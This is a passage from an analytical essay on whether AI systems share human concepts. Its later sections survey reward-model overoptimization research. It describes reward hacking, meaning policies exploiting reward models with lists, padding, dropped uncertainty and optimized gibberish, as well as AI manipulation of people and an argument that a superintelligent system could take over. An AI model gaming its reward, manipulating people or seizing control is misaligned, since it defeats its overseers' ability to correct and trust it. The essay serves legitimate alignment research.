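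Allowing for small errors doesn't solve the problem, because the theorem averages errors over ordinary inputs. If two systems gave different yes-or-no answers to one ordinary input in a million, knowing one system's answer would leave at most about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty about the other's. Their concepts would count as practically identical, but a search could still find mostly inputs on which they disagree.

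Wentworth and Lorell suggest that capable systems might agree more widely because a system that has to cope with errors in individual inputs will tend to track whatever is redundant across all of them. For instance, glare or a passing pedestrian could hide the five patches, so a network that has seen enough such photographs should learn to use more patches. This would narrow the gap, though ordinary accidents test a network much less thoroughly than a search does.

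### Whether image classifiers are a fair test

The failure of late-stage metamers to transfer to people and other classifiers counts against the natural abstraction hypothesis only if the hypothesis covers classifiers, and its defenders have a good reason to say it doesn't. Bob's latent has to account for everything that one part of the world reveals about another, but a classifier only has to tell its labels apart, so it can ignore most of a dog's shape if the fur is enough to identify the dog.

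Classifiers are also limited learners. The four adversarially trained classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested against each other correctly labeled only 71% to 80% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. Defenders of the claim can also point to Golan and colleagues' finding that classifiers that learned what each category looks like predicted people's judgments better.

A hypothesis about sufficiently capable systems is untestable if its defenders can dismiss any failure by calling the failing system incapable. To be testable, it has to predict that failures become rarer as systems improve. The trends so far don't clearly support this prediction. More accurate classifiers were worse at matching monkeys' leanings between categories. Gröger and colleagues tested the Platonic representation hypothesis and found that agreement on which inputs are neighbors remained after their calibration, but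 agreement on distances did not.

A fairer test would be to make metamers for a series of increasingly capable models that learned to predict or generate images, then measure whether people recognize more of the metamers as the models improve. The existing failures are strong evidence against the idea that every accurate system will share human concepts, but only weak evidence against Wentworth's claim about systems that model the world well.

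### Alignment by default

Wentworth uses the hypothesis to argue that an AI system could end up with human values even if developers make no special effort:

1. Human values are part of the natural abstraction "human", much as branching patterns are part of "tree".
2. A system that learns to predict the world will therefore contain a simple representation of human values, such as a direction in its activations.
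3. If developers then train the system on feedback about what people want, it can score well by using that representation.
4. The system may therefore pursue actual human values, even though the feedback was only a rough stand-in for them.

He gave the simple representation a 70% chance of existing. If it did, he gave alignment by this path a 10% to 20% chance, or about 10% overall once both estimates are combined. He argued only that alignment by default is possible, not that it is likely.

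The step from having a representation of human values to using it is the weakest. The feedback has to be good enough to point to human values but too noisy for the system to learn how people produce it, since modeling that process would score even better. "This window may not even exist," he writes. Convergence doesn't help with this step, because it concerns only which concepts a system has.

Wentworth's evidence doesn't fully establish that AI systems will share human concepts. It shows that networks have simple representations of things like trees, but researchers identify these representations mainly from ordinary inputs. A representation can match the human concept on those inputs and differ from it on inputs selected by a search. A system that chose actions to score as highly as possible on its representation of human values would be running such a search. Reward models, which learn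 to score a system's outputs as people would, test this danger more directly than image classifiers do.

AI systems may also be less likely to share our concept of human values than our concept of a tree. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth sets out where he disagrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI alignment. Yudkowsky comments that he wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI system. He expects much larger differences in concepts whose boundaries depend on how the thinker's own mind works, such as "easy to understand", and he counts human values among them.

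Another commenter objects that how humans work is part of the world an AI system has to predict, so a system that predicts people well will represent what they value. This is a reasonable argument about what the system will know, but the same commenter sees little reason to expect the system's own values to match the ones it represents. Experiments with cats and trucks can't settle the question, because neither concept depends much on how its user works.

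### Whether interpretability results will carry over

According to the universality claim, separately trained networks form the same features. If so, features that interpretability researchers find today should have counterparts in future models trained in broadly similar ways. Chan, Lang and Jenner describe the hoped-for result as "simple internal representations of many human concepts", which would make interpretability much more likely to succeed.

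Even if AI systems come to share human concepts, researchers may not be able to reuse today's measurements directly. Networks can store the same feature in different coordinates, so researchers would have to translate each direction or find the feature again. Methods for finding features could carry over more easily, and when researchers trained separate dictionaries for three vision models, the dictionaries shared a core of concepts.

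However, that core may cover less of each new model, since the share of matching neurons falls as models grow. This matters for safety because a new model's dangerous features may have no counterpart in older models. Recurring features make it easier to find a familiar concept in a new model, but they are much weaker grounds for concluding that the model has no unfamiliar ones.

Wentworth, whom Chan, Lang and Jenner quote, thinks interpretability is mainly about "mapping net-internal structures to corresponding high-level interpretable structures in the environment", and is concerned that many researchers neglect the environment. Chan, Lang and Jenner disagree because researchers already test what a feature means by tracing how the network computes it from inputs that people understand. This test is most convincing when it includes optimized inputs, because a feature that tracks dogs in photographs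 may also respond to something else.

### Whether models that resemble people are safer

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that human-like concepts can help make AI systems safer. They make human-like motives more likely, and people can more easily predict how such motives will apply in a new situation. Current AI systems learn from human writing first, so they understand honesty and helpfulness before developers train them to behave in particular ways, and that training can build on those concepts. Natural selection could not build on a concept of genetic fitness in the same way, because early humans had no such concept.

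Carlsmith acknowledges that a system can understand honesty without caring about it. His argument supports the modest conclusion that having human concepts makes a good outcome more likely. It doesn't show that every rise in measured similarity makes a model safer, because most similarity scores compare responses to photographs or captions and don't measure motives. Resistance to attack doesn't measure motives either, and Reznik and colleagues conclude from their results that researchers should evaluate it separately from agreement with people.

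Some ways of resembling people are also dangerous. A system that understands people well can deceive them more effectively, and one that resembles them could share their dishonesty or hunger for power. Carlsmith accepts that even minor flaws in human-like motives could be disastrous if a very powerful system pursued long-term goals with extreme force.

### The argument from alien extremes

Yudkowsky has long held that AI systems will not share human concepts. In a passage that Wentworth quotes, he calls an AI system "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Others cite adversarial examples as evidence for this view. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* warns that a network trained to recognize birds may instead have learned "a squiggly alien set in imagespace", and *reasons not to trust ai* treats adversarial inputs as a main piece of evidence for "alien concepts". The argument is that if the image a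 network rates as most birdlike looks like noise to people, the world an AI system rates as best may look just as worthless to them.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a somewhat different case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, compares AI training with evolution. Squirrels hoard nuts because the urge to hoard helped their ancestors survive, not necessarily because they understand winter. People like sweet food because sweetness was once a sign of nutrition, but the sweetest food they can now make is bad for them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give AI systems similar drives, which will no longer match what developers intended once the systems are more intelligent and have more options.

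Carlsmith reconstructs the book's full argument as follows. Current methods produce systems with "a complex tangle of strange alien drives" that happened to earn reward in training. Such a system most wants a world that people would find basically valueless. A superintelligent system could take over and get what it most wants, so building one with current methods would lead to a valueless world.

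This argument doesn't depend on AI systems having alien concepts. People understand genetic fitness but still pursue other things, such as dessert. The argument could therefore be true even if AI systems and people agreed about every concept, and unrecognizable metamers don't prove it. In his comment on Wentworth's post, Yudkowsky guesses that more of their disagreement is about whether training can direct an AI system toward any chosen goal. Wentworth replies that he doesn't expect current training methods to do this reliably either.

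### From an extreme input to an outcome

The noise-like images produced by unconstrained searches do not establish that AI systems would create worthless worlds. An unconstrained search can set every pixel independently, but an AI system can bring about only outcomes that its available actions lead to and consider only plans that it can think of, so its situation is closer to a search with a prior. Models that learn from examples also do not always yield noise when inputs are optimized to an extreme. People recognized the class visualizations of an adversarially trained ResNet50 about as accurately as photographs.

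Constraints can fail when optimization is strong enough, though. In the formula that weighs an image's probability against a unit's activation, the photograph scores higher than the noise image only until the weight on activation passes a threshold. Similarly, a taste for sweetness was a fairly good guide to nutrition until people could refine sugar. Realistic results can also be wrong. For example, Reznik and colleagues' classifiers put many object-like images in different categories than people did.

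Carlsmith disputes a different part of the argument. He argues that developers need a system to follow instructions and reject opportunities to go rogue, and only on the inputs it actually receives. They don't need to trust it to optimize the whole future. He compares this to image classifiers, which can be reliable enough for real use even though adversarial examples exist.

The comparison works best for a system that only responds to the inputs it is given. A system that makes plans partly chooses its own inputs, because planning is a search. If it rejects one harmful plan, the best remaining plan may be a close variant that its rule against harm just fails to exclude. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, and he shares the alarm about relying on smarter-than-human systems with strange drives. The strength of the argument from alien extremes therefore depends on how hard an AI system would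 search in places where its concepts differ from people's. Experiments with images show that such places exist and that a dedicated search finds them easily, but they don't measure how hard a future system would search.

### People as targets of optimization

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who helped run the cat-and-truck experiment, reasons in *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* that if perturbations that control a classifier also influence people a little, people may be open to similar control. He fears that an AI system generating video, sound and text for a particular person could be far more manipulative than Twitter, which he says only rearranges existing content and still sometimes keeps him scrolling for two hours.

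The measured effects support the first part of this argument but not the fear that perturbations could strongly control people. By his own account, the smallest perturbations biased people's choices by about 2% to 3%. Perturbations from adversarially trained networks had much larger effects because they visibly changed the picture. Changing what someone sees in a picture is also very different from changing what they believe or buy.

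The experiments could also understate the danger, because the searches ran against networks without feedback from people. A system that could observe one person's reactions could optimize against that person directly. The closest existing test is the macaque experiment, in which researchers fitted the model to each animal's own neurons. It is much better evidence than the other experiments that a search can target a brain, though it measured neural activity rather than choices.

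If a search for inputs that manipulate people has to use a model as a stand-in for a person, it should work better the more closely the model resembles people. The similarity that makes a model's behavior easier for people to predict would then also make people easier to manipulate.

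## Whether a learned model of human preference holds up when it is optimized against

Companies that build language models often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train a second network to write answers that the reward model scores highly. These answers are the optimized inputs, and the reward model is their generating model. Other reward models and people can act as observers, so this is the same transfer test as before, applied to a concept much closer to human values than "cat" or "truck".

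### From human comparisons to a score

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied this method to summaries of Reddit posts. People compared about 65,000 pairs of summaries and picked the better one in each. The reward model was a language model with an extra final stage that gave each summary y of a post x a single score r(x, y). Its loss for a pair was

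$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{better}}) - r(x, y_{\text{worse}})\big)$$

Here σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. When the difference is 0, the model predicts that people will split evenly, and when it is 2, the model predicts that they will pick the higher-scoring summary 88% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues then trained another language model, the policy, by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring summaries more probable. The full reward included a penalty for moving away from the policy's starting point π₀:

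$$r(x,y) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

The ideal solution has the same form as the formula that weighed an image's probability against a unit's activation. Here the starting policy is the prior, and the score replaces the activation. Lowering λ gives the score more weight.

People preferred summaries lightly optimized against the reward model to those from the starting policy. As optimization continued, people rated the summaries lower, and eventually the reward model's scores correlated negatively with human preferences.

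### A gold model in place of people

Measuring that rise and fall precisely takes far more human ratings than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimized answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

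They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the policy itself changes. To measure how far each method had moved, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original distribution of answers and the optimized one. For best-of-n this is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores fitted

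$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The best-of-n score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2 (illustrative values, not the paper's), the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25.

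| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1 billion | 19.72 | 4.44 | 0.50 |

Choosing from 100 answers already gives 94% of the best possible score. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, which are again made-up values, the peak is at a KL divergence of about 20. KL divergence doesn't measure effort on the same scale for the two methods, because reinforcement learning also changes the policy in ways that have little to do with the score.

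Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score rose higher before it fell. A larger policy made surprisingly little difference. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The reinforcement learning formula also seems to hold for methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to these methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

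### Two kinds of error

Why should the gold score fall, rather than just level off? Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus random noise, both normally distributed. Selecting a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, and the expected gain in gold score is a fixed fraction of the gain in proxy score:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

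If the two variances are equal, half of the gain is real, regardless of the amount of optimization. Noise of this kind makes the proxy overestimate the gain but never makes more optimization harmful.

A fall requires errors that grow as answers become less like the training data. For example, Gao and colleagues note that if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher after the extra length has stopped helping. They attribute β mostly to this second kind of error, which resembles the disagreements in the two-number world.

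The gold model's scores don't always match human preferences, though, as one published example shows. Asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the policy gave "A sponge" among its first ten answers, and the gold model scored it 0.48. The answer with the highest proxy score out of 30,000 described a pothole, and the gold model scored it 0.55. Most people would prefer the sponge. The proxies also shared the gold model's architecture and learned directly from its labels. By the standards for transfer between image classifiers, this tests transfer between very similar models, and people may start to disagree with the proxy after less optimization than the gold model does.

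### Several reward models at once

If the trouble comes from the quirks of one reward model, optimizing against several should help. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) with reward models trained on real human comparisons. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times. The 25 reward models at each size were about equally accurate on ordinary pairs.

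They first measured transfer between individual models, using best-of-n on Reddit summaries. With 3-billion-parameter models and n = 64, the selected summary scored 2.21 points above an average one on the model that selected it. The gain was 1.96 points (89% as large) on models with the same pretraining as the selecting model, and 1.68 points (76%) on models with different pretraining.

The last figure was also 76% at n = 2. The noise formula predicts a constant fraction, so over this range the models differed in something close to random error. The signal they shared was whatever they had all learned from the same comparisons, which may not be what people want. Two models with different pretraining picked the same summary out of 64 as best only 26% of the time, yet each rated the other's choice well above average.

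Reinforcement learning optimized more strongly against the reward models, and scores did fall. The next table shows scores for summaries optimized against the smallest reward models, either one alone or the average of five. The scores come from a much larger reward model that was not used in the optimization.

| Penalty λ | One reward model | Five, same pretraining | Five, different pretraining |
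|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |

With the weakest penalty, the score dropped from its best value by 1.4 points for the single model, 0.9 for five models with shared pretraining, and 0.5 for five with different pretraining. Even changing the random seed during pretraining evidently produces more varied errors than changing it during fine-tuning.

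For the largest reward models, this evaluator's scores still improved at the weakest penalty. But the evaluator was trained on the same comparisons as those models, so it could share the errors it was meant to detect. Scores from a separate judge, PaLM 2, which was not trained on those comparisons, declined in more cases.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reported a more hopeful result from a synthetic experiment, in which performance stayed close to its best however long the optimization ran. Eisenstein and colleagues found more persistent problems, and I give their result more weight because they used human data.

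### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also examined how optimization changed the answers. In one set of human comparisons, only about 8% of the answers contained lists, and people preferred these no more than other answers. After optimization against five reward models with different pretraining, about half of the answers contained lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries instead became short and left out numbers, presumably because a vague statement is harder to get wrong.

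A made-up example shows why averaging doesn't prevent this. Suppose reward model m scores an answer as

$$r_m = q + 0.1\,\ell + e_m$$

where q is the answer's quality, ℓ is its number of unnecessary sentences and eₘ is an error peculiar to that model. If the individual errors are independent, averaging five models cuts their variance to a fifth. The term 0.1ℓ is the same in every model, so it survives intact. Twenty unnecessary sentences add 2 points to every score. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement, as some of the ensembles did, makes no difference either, because the models agree about the extra sentences. *Judging the Judges* (2026) builds disagreement between AI judges into the training signal, and the same limit would apply to it.

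Reward models can share errors because they were trained on the same data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) studied four reward models trained on one dataset and found that such models often exaggerate slight leanings in the human choices they learned from. Shared errors can also come from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared ten leading reward models and found that those built on Llama consistently differed in values from those built on Gemma. It traced these differences to the underlying language models. An ensemble that mixes the two kinds might cancel the differences, but not any biases that Llama and Gemma share.

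Metamers made for several image networks at once have the same weakness, since they can still contain patterns that all the networks use and people ignore.

### Current reward models and judges

Newer reward models are more accurate on ordinary pairs, but that accuracy is a poor guide to how they perform under optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied language models that read two stories and choose the better one. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with a gold model more often than judges that answered immediately. But when both kinds were used to train policies, in seven of eight comparisons the policy trained with the immediate judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold model. In another test, a judge with 79.2% accuracy worked better for training than a later version with 82.3% accuracy.

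The gold model was also a quick judge from the Qwen3 family, so it may have been biased toward the quick judges' stories. A different Qwen3 model showed no clear preference, choosing the quick judges' stories in 42 of 80 cases. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a quick judge's best policy began with the same line, which a person reading several of them would surely have noticed. Raychev and colleagues collected no human ratings of the optimized stories.

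Whether an exploit found on one model works on others depends on the exploit, but some work on many models. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one altered to exploit reward models. On average, each model preferred the good answer 67.5% to 84.1% of the time. Removing expressions of uncertainty was especially effective, and one model preferred the good answer to one altered this way only 21% of the time.

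Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked how exploits developed during training. Their reward came from an AI judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. At regular points, they took the criteria that the judge newly marked as met and calculated what share a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% for medical questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

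The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions. Both judges gave credit for partly met criteria, for claims the answer never stated and for text that was merely on topic. The stronger judge's errors were therefore not unique to it, but both judges come from OpenAI, so shared training may explain the overlap.

Other exploits hardly transfer between models. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) searched for bad answers that three leading reward models would score highly. One model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the question, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. The answers transferred weakly from the first model and not at all between the other two.

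This is weaker evidence of model-specific quirks than it seems, because the search also rewarded low scores from a second reward model. For two of the three targets, that second model was the third target, so the search favored inputs that failed to transfer to it. Nakkiran similarly designed perturbations to fool only one network.

### What people think of heavily optimized answers

Bukharin and colleagues also ran one of the few direct tests on people. Four annotators compared optimized answers with ordinary ones without knowing how each had been produced. Some of the optimized answers came from the adversarial search, and others came from normal reinforcement learning run for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

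| Reward model | Judged worse: too much ordinary training | Judged worse: adversarial search |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron 340B | 18% | 79% |

Each percentage is based on only about 50 pairs, but the gap between the columns is far too large to be due to chance. Even well past the point of best performance, ordinary training mostly produced answers that people found no worse. Many bad answers had high scores, but finding them reliably required a search designed to look for them.

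AI judges did not always notice that the adversarial answers were worse. Llama 405B judged only 24% of those written for the Llama-Nemotron reward model to be worse, compared with 83% for people. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which counted the AI judge's verdict only if it stayed the same when the answers' order was swapped. But Bukharin and colleagues suspect that such answers also mislead AI judges, and both the reward model and the judge descend from Llama 3.

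A search that isn't restricted to natural language can exploit a reward model even further. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) optimized text against a reward model that ranked first on a standard benchmark. The optimized gibberish scored 43.8 on average, compared with 17.5 for answers written by GPT-5 and −3.4 for random tokens. All 800 optimized samples outscored GPT-5's answer to the same question. Random tokens scored low, so the model rewards only particular nonsense that a search can find, not nonsense in general. The optimized gibberish is the closest parallel in language to the noise-like metamers of image networks, although Zhang and colleagues did not test whether it fools other reward models.

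Adversarial training helps here, as it does for images. Bukharin and colleagues added the bad answers they had found to a reward model's training data. After two rounds of this, the same search found no new ones, though a different search might. Policies could then train against the reward model about three times as long before quality fell.

### Agreement over a range of optimization

The curves suggest measuring how closely a reward model shares people's concept of a good answer by how far one can optimize against it before people stop agreeing with it. For the illustrative constants above, the gold and proxy scores rise together up to a KL divergence of 6.25, beyond which the gold score falls while the proxy score keeps rising. With a better proxy, the gold score starts to fall at a higher KL divergence.

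Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, show how to estimate the start of the curve from human ratings before optimizing anything. They prove that for a small KL divergence D, the average human rating rises by approximately

$$A\sqrt{D} + B\,D$$

which has the same form as the best-of-n formula, since d is the square root of D. A is √2 times the correlation between the reward model and people, multiplied by the standard deviation of the human ratings. With a correlation of 0.5 and D = 0.1, the first term alone predicts an improvement of 0.22 standard deviations. B depends largely on how people rate the answers at the extremes of the reward model's scores. Two reward models can therefore correlate equally well with people and still differ in how soon their benefits begin to fade.

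Using both terms predicted ratings of new items better than using A alone. But Choi and colleagues tested the formula only up to D = 0.1, which is less optimization pressure than picking the better of two answers (D = 0.19). The formula therefore can't reliably predict where the peak lies, and finding it still requires ratings of heavily optimized answers.

The range also depends on the observer and the search. If people's ratings peak while other reward models' scores are still rising, the models share a preference that people lack. If people's ratings and the other models' scores start to fall together, the search has found a quirk of the generating model. Measuring both during the same optimization would distinguish these cases, but most experiments so far have measured only the models' scores. A range measured with best-of-n would not protect against a search that can produce text outside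 natural language, as the gibberish shows.

Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may not hold for future systems that can manipulate the proxy deliberately, which their policies were too weak to do. This matters for alignment by default, where the system itself would do the searching.
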